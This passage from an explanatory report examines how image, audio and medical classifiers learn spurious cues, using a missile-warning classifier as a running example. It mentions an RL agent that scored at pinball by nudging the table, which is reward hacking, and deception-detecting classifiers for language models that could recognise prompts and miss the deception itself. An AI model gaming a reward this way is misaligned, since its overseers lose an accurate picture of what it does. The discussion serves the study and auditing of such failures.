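The worked launch example shows how both sides could be right. In a conflict test, the classifier follows place every time, so it appears to ignore motion. Yet if an experimenter hides the place cue, it follows motion and still gets 85% right, and if the experimenter hides motion instead, it stays at 95%. If both cues were perfect, hiding either one might not lower accuracy, and only a conflict test would show which one the classifier follows when they disagree. A conflict test better predicts what happens when an enemy moves a missile somewhere misleading, while hiding a cue shows what happens if a sensor stops supplying one kind of information.

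An account that is correct for ImageNet networks may not hold for networks trained on other data. When Burgert and colleagues applied their test to other networks, those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on overhead images of the ground depended more on texture. Launch sensors produce another kind of image, so their developers would have to repeat the tests.

### Whether scale and pretraining help

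Most of the networks described so far are small by 2026 standards. Developers now often start from a *pretrained* model, which has already learned from a very large collection, and either adjust it to their task or use it as it is. Such a model has seen far more animals in far more places, so it might rely less on the background.

Xiao and colleagues' figures seem to support this. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, changing the class of the background cost 6.0 points, compared with 14.3 for the one trained on the nine classes. But the two networks were almost equally accurate on the random backgrounds, at 76.3% and 75.6%. The gap was smaller because the first network did worse on same-class backgrounds, with 82.3% against 89.9%. It gained less from a helpful background but was hardly any better at coping with a misleading one. (A gap can shrink from either end, so it is best to ask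 for both scores.)

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) ran a much larger test on 35 models, including CLIP. They collected objects from 918 ImageNet classes and 1,137 backgrounds, and painted the original object out of each background. They then pasted in other objects, ranked from closely related to the original to unrelated. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as the objects became less related, by about 9 to 19 points in total. Learning from captions had therefore not stopped CLIP from relying on the background.

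Bersch and colleagues' scale rates two classes as similar if ten trained classifiers represent them similarly, which risks circularity. They found the same decline with scales derived from several other vision models, but scales based on word meanings gave different curves. The result therefore applies to classes that networks represent similarly, which may not be the ones a person would call related. On some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to the scene.

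Six representative models named the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, choosing among a thousand possible classes. The software that filled the holes could account for some of that accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such software because it might learn, for instance, to fill a gap on a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the filling, which reduces the risk, but those people might miss fainter traces of an object.

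In one vision transformer examined closely, some of the errors occurred even though many patches of the picture, taken separately, pointed to the correct object. The network lost this information when it combined the patches into one answer. A pretrained model may therefore contain the right information and still classify the picture by its background.

Roder and Schweighofer tested three pretrained models on Waterbirds without training them on it. CLIP classified 60.0% of the pictures correctly overall and 31.5% in its worst group. SAM3, a model built to find and outline objects, scored 64.1% and 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, scored 86.5% and 70.6%, but the researchers had told it to ignore the background. Its worst-group score was still below the 74.9% of the ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

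These figures need careful interpretation because the pretrained models were never given the dataset's definitions of its classes, whereas the ResNet-50 was trained on thousands of examples labelled by those definitions. A pretrained model could take "waterbird" to mean a bird on water, which is a reasonable reading of the word. This would produce the same errors as a shortcut, but the cause would be a specification gap. CLIP and SAM3 also did worse overall than labelling every image "landbird", which would score 78% on the standard test set, so reliance on the background may not be the only problem.

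### The same test with sounds

Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, planted background sounds in recordings, such as vacuum cleaner noise behind coughing. The background was 8 decibels quieter than the main sound, a typical difference in everyday surroundings. Human annotators checked more than 50,000 mixtures and kept 16,378 in which both sounds were clear.

The task was few-shot classification. A program receives one or five labelled recordings of each new class and must sort further recordings by comparing them with these examples. (Analysts who had seen only a few flights of a new missile would be in a similar position.) In the matched test, the new recordings had the same backgrounds as the examples of their class. In the mismatched test, backgrounds that went with one class could appear with others. The table shows accuracy with five examples per class for a simple method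 that compares each recording with the average of the examples:

| Network that processes the sound | Matched | Mismatched | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64 (small, four layers) | 71.9% | 61.2% | 10.8 |
| ResNet12 | 79.3% | 68.9% | 10.5 |
| CLAP (pretrained) | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 |
| AudioMAE (pretrained) | 93.1% | 80.0% | 13.0 |
| AST (pretrained) | 95.9% | 87.4% | 8.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio (pretrained, 7 billion parameters) | 94.7% | 85.0% | 9.7 |

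Pretraining raised accuracy on mismatched recordings by more than 20 points over the smallest network in most cases. But accuracy still fell by around 10 points from matched to mismatched recordings, and errors increased by a larger proportion. Qwen2-Audio's error rate nearly tripled, from 5.3% to 15.0%, while Conv64's rose by just over a third. Some of the higher accuracy may also be because the pretraining data covered the kinds of sound in the test.

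The researchers also removed the background from the new recordings. Accuracy was better than with mismatched backgrounds but worse than with matched ones. If the background were only noise, the clean recordings should have been the easiest to classify. The matching background evidently helped the methods, although accuracy on the clean recordings may also have been lower because they generally differ from the noisy examples.

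More examples sometimes made the model rely more on the background. With the simple method, Conv64's performance fell by 2.3 points when it had one example per class and by 10.8 points when it had five. Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that extra examples can reinforce the background when they all share it. They conclude that every method does worse on mismatched recordings, whatever the size of the network or the number of examples. In their figures, however, three methods did no worse when Conv64 had a single example, though the differences were small.

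The method of comparison mattered more than the size of the network. A background changed the strength of a recording's internal representation more than its direction, and methods that measure plain distance treat a change in strength as a change of class. A method that spreads labels between neighbouring recordings reduced the fall to between 1.5 and 2.6 points for the four pretrained networks. However, it processes all the new recordings together, and a missile-warning crew cannot wait for a batch, so they might not get this benefit.

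These tests suggest that larger pretrained models make fewer mistakes on misleading backgrounds but still lose accuracy because of them, often by about 10 points. In every comparison, the models also differ in training data and design, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the improvement comes from size.

### What a planted cue leaves out

An experimenter who plants a cue knows what to test for, but developers usually don't, and even careful experimenters can miss a cue. In the face experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, the networks classified the matched pictures perfectly, but none of ethnicity, gender or age was enough to explain their success, so they must have been using something else that nobody had labelled.

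Planted cues are also often cruder than natural ones. Waterbirds uses only four kinds of background and groups birds by class and background, regardless of species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smaller groups, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most methods designed to resist the shortcut. A good score for "waterbirds on land" can therefore hide poor results for particular species. The paper also tests a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so some of the errors in older results may have come from wrong labels in the dataset.

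Sagawa and colleagues also found similar gaps with cues that nobody had planted. In a collection of celebrity photographs where blond hair is rare among men, a classifier trained in the ordinary way to predict hair colour had 94.8% average accuracy but 41.1% accuracy on its worst group. In a collection of sentence pairs where words such as "never" and "nothing" often go with the label "contradiction", the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. The researchers could measure both gaps only because they had a particular cue in mind and could mark where it was present.

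The size of the effect in a planted experiment depends partly on the experimenter's choices, such as how often the cue matches the label in training (95% in Waterbirds), so it can't be used to estimate how often deployed classifiers rely on shortcuts. Real cues also tend to occur together. A launch site is associated with a viewing angle, a local climate, a usual direction of flight and perhaps a particular sensor. If a developer swapped only the coordinates in a test, the classifier could still recognise the site from the other cues. Accuracy would hardly fall, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores location.

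## Observation: models that failed on data from a new place

Classifiers also pick up spurious cues that nobody planted. Researchers usually notice when a model that did well on held-out data does badly on data from another hospital, camera or sensor. That result shows only that accuracy fell, though people often read more into it. General Simpson's account of the target recogniser, for example, establishes only a fall in accuracy. A model could have used a particular cue if the input contains the cue and the cue was correlated with the label in training. To find out whether the model did use it, researchers have to change the cue and keep everything else the same.

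### Animals in front of an unfamiliar camera

A camera trap is a fixed camera that biologists use to photograph animals, triggered when something warm or moving passes. Its background hardly changes from picture to picture, much as a geosynchronous satellite always views a given launch site from the same angle. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest to test whether a network could identify animals at sites that were not in its training data. They trained it on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures from nine others and, for comparison, on pictures taken at the original ten on different days. All the cameras were in one region, so the species and vegetation were broadly the same across sites.

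| Input to the network | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The network could have used the background as a cue. Each site had its own mix of species, so a network that recognised a hillside could guess the animal most often seen there. A launch classifier that recognises a test range could likewise guess the most common label for images of that range.

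Cropping the pictures is the closest thing to a test of whether the network relied on the background. It removed most of the background and cut the gap between familiar and new sites from 22 points to 11. This is consistent with the network relying partly on the background, but cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, which should help at every site. The remaining 11 points need some other explanation, such as different lighting or camera angles. In one failure, the network classified a bobcat as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84, an error that the bobcat's unfamiliar pose could explain without any spurious cue.

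More pictures from the same sites hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that the network needed 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new sites as it did at familiar ones with 500. The estimate is rough because the lines they fitted follow the data only loosely.

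Models were much better at finding animals at new sites than at identifying their species. A separate model that drew boxes around animals scored about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones, on a measure that combines missed animals and false alarms. When it could use its most confident picture from each burst, it scored about 85% at both. If the same holds for launches, a classifier might still detect a launch from a new site but get the type of rocket wrong, and an overall score for the system could hide those errors.

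*WildIng* (2026) still uses these pictures, along with others from the African savanna, to test a model meant to cope with changes of region. The two collections differ in animals and landscape as well as camera, so a fall in accuracy from one to the other would be harder to explain than a fall between two cameras in the same desert.

### What an X-ray reveals about its hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much information a chest X-ray contains about where it came from. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they gathered 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one neural network on the NIH X-rays, one on the Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

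They scored each network by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false ones. The AUC equals the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
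|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the pooled pictures but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai pictures had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. The pooled score also counts how often the network ranks a sick Mount Sinai patient above a healthy NIH patient, which it can do just by recognising the hospital.

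Consider a rule that ignores the patient and gives every Mount Sinai picture a high score and every NIH picture a low one. Its AUC is the average of two shares: the pneumonia cases it scores high and the other pictures it scores low. With the pneumonia rates above and the sizes of the two test sets,

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\,(0.915+0.798)\approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, which used no information from the lungs, and it scored 0.861, higher than the trained network's score at either hospital.

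The researchers trained a network to tell which hospital a picture came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 pictures from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because much of the rest of the picture also identified it. When the researchers divided pictures from a sample of the NIH set into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per picture were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

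Even a single hospital contains such cues. A network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model trained and used only in that hospital could still learn to use the department as a cue for pneumonia.

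None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. The network trained only on Mount Sinai also did better on the pooled pictures (0.862) than on either hospital alone, although it could not have learned a difference between the two. It may have given the Mount Sinai pictures higher scores because the patients there were sicker. Most of those pictures came from portable machines, which are used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

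The labels also differed. Software extracted them from the radiologists' reports, and for Mount Sinai it counted any report that mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore comes from different definitions of "pneumonia", which is a specification gap in addition to the data gap.

The size of the fall is also a poor way to judge which network is best. The score of the network trained on both hospitals fell the most, from 0.931 to 0.815, but it was still the highest in Indiana. Even so, the network would have been a disappointing tool there, because with its threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it flagged 77% of patients without pneumonia, compared with 29% in the pooled test.

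### Changing the cue to see whether the model used it

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the networks were using the hospital to predict pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. If the networks were using the hospital as a cue, a more uneven split should raise their scores on patients from those two hospitals but not on patients from Indiana.

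| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new pictures from the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The score on images from the training hospitals rose when either hospital had more of the cases, and when the cases were divided evenly, the gap between that score and the Indiana score almost vanished. The fall in the Indiana score is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error around 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

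The experiment doesn't show which feature of the pictures identified the hospital. A study of COVID-19 came closer to finding such a feature. In 2020, many developers had to build their datasets from whatever X-rays they could find, and they often took those of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Every difference between the sources then matches the label perfectly, just as place would in a launch archive with no exceptions. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, quotes one of them, Joseph Janizek, who calls this "worst-case confounding" and says it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

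DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The positive pictures came from a public collection of 408 images, many cut out of scientific papers, and the negative ones came from the NIH. A network trained on this dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out pictures and 0.76 on pictures from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The researchers had expected the Valencia data to be safer, because both classes came from one region and were published by one research team. But a network trained on the Valencia data had an AUC of 0.995 on pictures from the same source and 0.70 on the first dataset.

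They also checked whether something other than wrong cues could explain the drop in performance. Performance dropped just as much for simpler networks, and for networks tested under a stricter definition that counted a picture as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. This second result made it less likely that the networks had learned real signs of disease that some infected patients didn't show.

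X-rays carry a marker for the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The network's estimate of the probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two for the uninfected patient, and fell from above 99.99% to about 98.8% for the infected patient. They also swapped random patches of the same size a thousand times, which generally changed the output far less, so damage from cutting and pasting cannot explain the result.

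The network therefore used the marker but also other cues, since the infected patient's X-ray still got a confident "positive". Single pictures like these don't show how much the marker matters on average, which could also vary from one network to the next. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models because randomness in training means the same training procedure can produce a range of different models.

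Surgeons mark suspicious skin lesions with violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) used three sets of images, with 130 lesions in each, to test how the ink affected a skin-cancer network approved as a medical device in Europe. Ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared. The reason is less clear. The network may have learned from a spurious correlation in its training data that doctors mark the lesions they worry about. Or it may have mistaken violet ink for the irregular pigment of a melanoma, which could happen even if no training picture contained any ink.

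The harm also depends on the task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept pictures with ink in its dataset because every lesion in it needed surgery and there were no harmless moles to misjudge. The paper did note a theoretical risk that surgeons might outline the more suspicious melanomas differently.

The evidence about rulers, which doctors place beside a lesion to show its size, is weaker. In a January 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, Pathak, Gupta and Jain list rulers among the cues that skin-lesion models rely on, but they give no accuracy figures. They credit the finding to a 2019 paper by Winkler and colleagues in one place and to a different team in another. Winkler's study from that year was about ink.

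### Shortcuts that still work in the new place

A shortcut can still work on data from a new place. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray about as well at unfamiliar hospitals as at familiar ones. If men were more often infected at both, a network that predicted infection partly from sex would keep some of its accuracy at the unfamiliar hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that testing at an outside hospital may not be enough to reveal a bad model.

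They suggest that the direction of the X-ray beam could work the same way, but their data make that doubtful. In the Valencia data, the beam had passed from front to back in 58% of the pictures from the positive source and 5% of those from the negative one. In the other dataset, it had done so in 26% of the positive pictures and 40% of the negative ones. A network could recognise the direction in both datasets, but a rule learned from one would mislead it on the other. The beam direction can therefore hardly explain the accuracy that remained, though it may help explain why accuracy fell.

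This also affects their boldest conclusion, that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The networks lost about half of their AUC above chance when tested on data from a new place. The claim that shortcuts account for some of the remaining half is based on cues the networks could have used, which is weaker evidence than the swapped markers.

Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that might work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that detects tubes would score well wherever doctors follow this practice, but it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing in more hospitals would not reveal the fault unless the testers scored untreated patients separately. Likewise, a launch classifier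 that relied on location could pass a test on another country's archive if that country also kept its missile ranges apart from its spaceports.

### The network that learned the weather

The most famous example of a classifier that learned the wrong cue probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs held back from training but no better than guessing on a new batch. Somebody then noticed that all the original photographs with tanks were taken in one kind of weather and all those without tanks in another, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

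*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, traces the story through several decades of retellings. The earliest written version it quotes is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus told it again in a book the same year and left that word out. The details vary between versions. In the Dreyfus version, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. Fraser (1998) says they were photographed under cloud, and adds that there were 200 photographs, half of them locked in a vault. He admits that the story "might be apocryphal" but thinks it doesn't matter. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 2011 that the two rolls of film had been developed differently. In other versions, the network learns the time of day or tells American tanks from Russian ones. None of these versions names the researchers or cites a report.

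In 1962–63, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A related technical report from 1962 describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the pictures, which would have made this mistake difficult.

The story probably comes from Edward Fredkin, another computer scientist. In a 2013 e-mail, he recalled a talk he had heard about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He told the speaker that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He didn't claim that anyone had checked. The investigation suggests that the talk was about Kanal's project and that people who repeated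 the remark turned an objection into a result. This is plausible but partly a guess, since Fredkin did not name the speaker.

As a case report, the tank story contains only a claim about what a network could have used. There is no evidence that the network's accuracy fell or that it used brightness. Since the Army classified the reports, outsiders can't rule out a failure, but they have no reason to assume one. The AI Incident Database still has an entry called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", although the report filed there, *Report 422*, is the investigation that calls the story a legend. Anyone who counts entries to estimate how often such failures happen will include this one.

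Real experiments can also turn into legends. In a popular story, a network learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, researchers trained the classifier badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

### Newer reports, and classifiers that read text

Pathak and colleagues collect examples from many other fields, several from papers published in 2024 and 2025, including chest X-ray models that overfit to the hospital that supplied the images, programs that identify the microphone instead of the speaker, and motion-sensing software that relies on the device or its sampling rate. An older example from computer security resembles launch warning. Some intrusion detectors treat rare network addresses as a sign of attack, so they raise alarms over new but harmless traffic.

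The review is useful as a list of possible problems. But its table puts "fails with new devices" in the same column as "learns mic characteristics rather than vocal identity". The first is a fall in accuracy, while the second is a claim about which cues the model used, which needs much more evidence. The review gives no scores for either problem, whether on data from the training setting or from elsewhere.

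For text, the review lists programs that judge a sentence's mood from its emojis and punctuation, and others that guess an answer from the form of the question. It gives no figures for these either, whereas Sagawa and colleagues report figures for their test of sentence pairs.

Developers also train classifiers to flag harmful or deceptive output from language models. Some take the text as input, and others take the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Such a classifier would have the same problem as the COVID-19 networks if all its deceptive examples came from one set of prompts and all its honest ones from another. It could then score almost perfectly on held-out examples by recognising the prompts. Its score might fall on new prompts, but to find out whether it had relied on the prompts, the developers would have to vary the share of deceptive examples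 in each set, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospitals.

### How often this happens

We can't judge from these examples how common the problem is, because researchers did not pick them at random. The COVID-19 team chose a task in which they already suspected shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found better performance on data from the training hospitals than on data from elsewhere in three of five comparisons, but all five involved the same network design and the same three hospital systems, and they had not fixed their analysis plan in advance. In the two comparisons that showed no clear fall, the test data came from Indiana, which had only 39 cases, too few to detect a modest fall.

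Publication distorts the picture further. Let $\pi$ be the true share of classifiers that fail in a new place, $a$ the chance that a failure gets published and $b$ the chance that a successful test does. The share of failures among published tests is

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)\,b}$$

Suppose 10% of classifiers fail, and journals favor surprising failures, so that $a=0.5$ and $b=0.05$. Then 53% of published tests are failures. Now suppose 50% fail, but companies publish successes far more often than failures, so that $a=0.05$ and $b=0.5$. Then only 9% of published tests are failures. Failures would be much more common in the literature in the first case, even though classifiers fail five times less often. The formula also leaves out every classifier that nobody tested in a new place.

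*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the problem is real but exaggerated. If it were common and serious, people could point to plenty of deployed systems that it had made useless, instead of a story from the 1960s. The investigation also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to rely on brightness, because developers usually standardise their pictures, alter them at random during training and start from a pretrained network.

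These precautions help less than the argument implies. The camera-trap network had been pretrained on a large collection, and Beery and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured its training pictures, yet its error rate still more than doubled at new sites. The hospital and COVID-19 networks were pretrained too. The argument is correct that complete failure is unusual in these studies. The camera-trap network identified 59% of the animals correctly at new sites, and the pneumonia networks did much better than chance wherever they were tested. A partial failure is harder to notice, and it may still be serious if the errors fall on the cases that matter most.

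The shortage of known failures in deployed systems is also weak evidence, because an operator needs the right answers to notice a drop in accuracy. A hospital can eventually compare a model's output with what happened to the patient. A missile-warning centre can check its classifier against tests and wartime launches, but the public is unlikely to see the results. So both $a$ and $b$ are close to zero, and we can learn almost nothing about $\pi$ from the public record.

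## Saliency analysis: what it finds and what it misses

Zech and colleagues had the X-rays and could retrain their networks repeatedly, so they could show that the networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. An auditor who receives a finished classifier usually has less access, and commonly uses *saliency analysis* instead. It scores how much each part of one input contributed to the model's output. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map laid over the picture. For a missile track, they form a short list with one number each for speed, altitude, place and any other inputs.

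### Four ways to compute the scores

Let $S(x)$ be the classifier's score for one class, such as "missile". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give formulas for most of the common methods. The simplest is the *input gradient*:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

An input's gradient is the rate at which the class score would change if that input changed slightly and the others stayed the same. Pixels share a scale, so an analyst can compare their gradients directly, but the features of a track have different scales. If developers store altitude in metres instead of kilometres, its gradient becomes a thousand times smaller although the classifier behaves exactly as before. They therefore need to standardise the inputs before comparing gradients.

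Gradients can also be small where the classifier is most certain. In the launch example, the probability of a missile is 99% when place and motion both point to one, and 77% when only place does. At 99% the probability has little room left to rise, and its gradient with respect to place is about 19 times smaller than at 77%.

*Integrated gradients* avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $b$ to the real one. The score of feature $i$ is

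$$I_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(b+t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

where $g_i$ is the input gradient for that feature. The scores sum to $S(x)-S(b)$, so each one is a part of the difference between two outputs. The baseline is supposed to represent the absence of the features, and for images it is often a black picture. A launch can't have an absence of place, so for a track somebody has to choose another launch, real or imaginary, as the comparison.

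*Grad-CAM* uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds coarse maps $A^k$ of where in the picture the network detected various learned features. The method averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{CAM}}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

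Grad-CAM produces a blurred patch over the region that raised the score. It needs a convolutional layer, which a classifier that receives a plain list of numbers doesn't have. If a network scanned a track second by second, Grad-CAM could show which part of the flight mattered, but it couldn't separate speed from altitude within that part.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, $z_{ij}$:

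$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If a unit has relevance 4 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes relevance of 3 back to the first and 1 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. In networks built from a common type of unit, without constant terms, one version of the rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, so agreement between two methods is not always independent evidence.

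A high saliency score on part of an infrared image shows where the cue is, but not whether the network used its brightness, outline or texture. For track features, a high score on "place" identifies the cue directly. A low score on "place" is harder to interpret, because the launch site can also affect how the missile appears to move when a satellite views it from a fixed position.

### What 37% of the attribution is worth

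The launch classifier in the worked example computes the log-odds of a missile as $2.94\,s_p+1.73\,s_m$, where $s_p$ (place) and $s_m$ (motion) are each +1 if the cue points to a missile and −1 if it points to a space launcher. When both cues point to a missile, integrated gradients with a neutral baseline of zero gives place a score of 2.94 and motion 1.73, as does LRP. Place therefore gets 63% of the total and motion 37%. (Adebayo and colleagues print half these scores for linear models, but the halves would not add up to the output.)

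The 37% is misleading because, in the worked example, motion affects the classifier's confidence but never changes its decision. Attribution divides up the size of the log-odds, while the decision depends only on their sign.

The shares also depend on the baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between the launch and the baseline, so the same decision can get any of these explanations:

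| Baseline launch | Score for place | Score for motion | Share for place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (both cues zero) | 2.94 | 1.73 | 63% |
| Launcher from a spaceport, typical motion | 5.89 | 3.47 | 63% |
| Launcher from a missile range, typical motion | 0 | 3.47 | 0% |
| Missile from a spaceport, typical motion | 5.89 | 0 | 100% |
| Missile from a missile range, typical motion | 0 | 0 | undefined |

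Every row is arithmetically correct. If the baseline is a space launcher that flew from a missile range, place has an attribution of zero because it is the same in both launches. A classifier that always relies on place then appears to ignore it. An auditor who receives the attributions without the baseline can't tell which comparison they describe.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Saliency maps have nevertheless exposed shortcuts that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network pretrained on other pictures, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. LRP maps highlighted the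 horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher-vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

The researchers then checked whether the tag affected the answer. When they cut it out of horse pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" score fell substantially, but the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the map, which the researchers had used to decide what to edit.

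They first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps, but checking maps one by one is too slow for a large dataset. Their spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) automates part of the search. It computes an LRP map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones, then looks for a gap in the results that indicates well-separated groups. A person inspects only those groups. For horses, it found four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

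That result shows the method can recover a known cue. Its findings on aeroplanes are more impressive, because the researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong. The neural network accepts only square pictures, so software had padded the edges of those that weren't square. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

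A cue can form a group in this way only if it affects many pictures and appears in similar positions. A faint difference spread over the whole image might not stand out. Somebody also has to judge each group, which can be hard. Hurdles, for example, are good evidence of a ridden horse but no evidence about a horse in a field.

For launches, the software would group lists of scores instead of maps. The worked example has only four possible lists. In about 185 of the 1,000 launches, place and motion would have scores of opposite sign. An auditor who looked at those launches would see, without needing any labels, that the classifier's answer followed place every time.

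Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a video pinball game better than people do. Its maps showed no relevance on the flippers, because it had learned to score without them by nudging the table. The specification was at fault, since the game's score rewarded something its designers would regard as cheating. Saliency maps rarely expose a specification gap so clearly. If a crew needs to know about attacks but the classifier was trained to detect missiles, its maps could be centred on the missile and show no sign of the gap.

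In another well-known demonstration, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used a method called LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. LIME runs the classifier on altered versions of an input and fits a simple linear model to the results. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) lists this study among those that made saliency look like an effective way to find shortcuts. But Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained the classifier badly, and anyone can recognise snow in a picture. The horse tag is therefore better evidence that maps can lead to discoveries. The wolf study supports only the narrower claim that a map can make a conspicuous cue visible to people when the classifier does depend on it.

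According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, such audits have repeatedly uncovered failures in otherwise accurate models. Researchers can't tell from these successes how often an audit misses a shortcut or reports one that isn't there. To measure that, they need to test audits on classifiers whose cues they already know.

### Maps from networks with random weights

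In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues started from the minimal requirement that a map explaining what a network learned should change if the network's weights are destroyed. They replaced the weights of an image network, Inception v3, with random numbers, one block at a time, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the maps after each of the 17 steps. They did the same with smaller networks trained on digits and on pictures of clothing.

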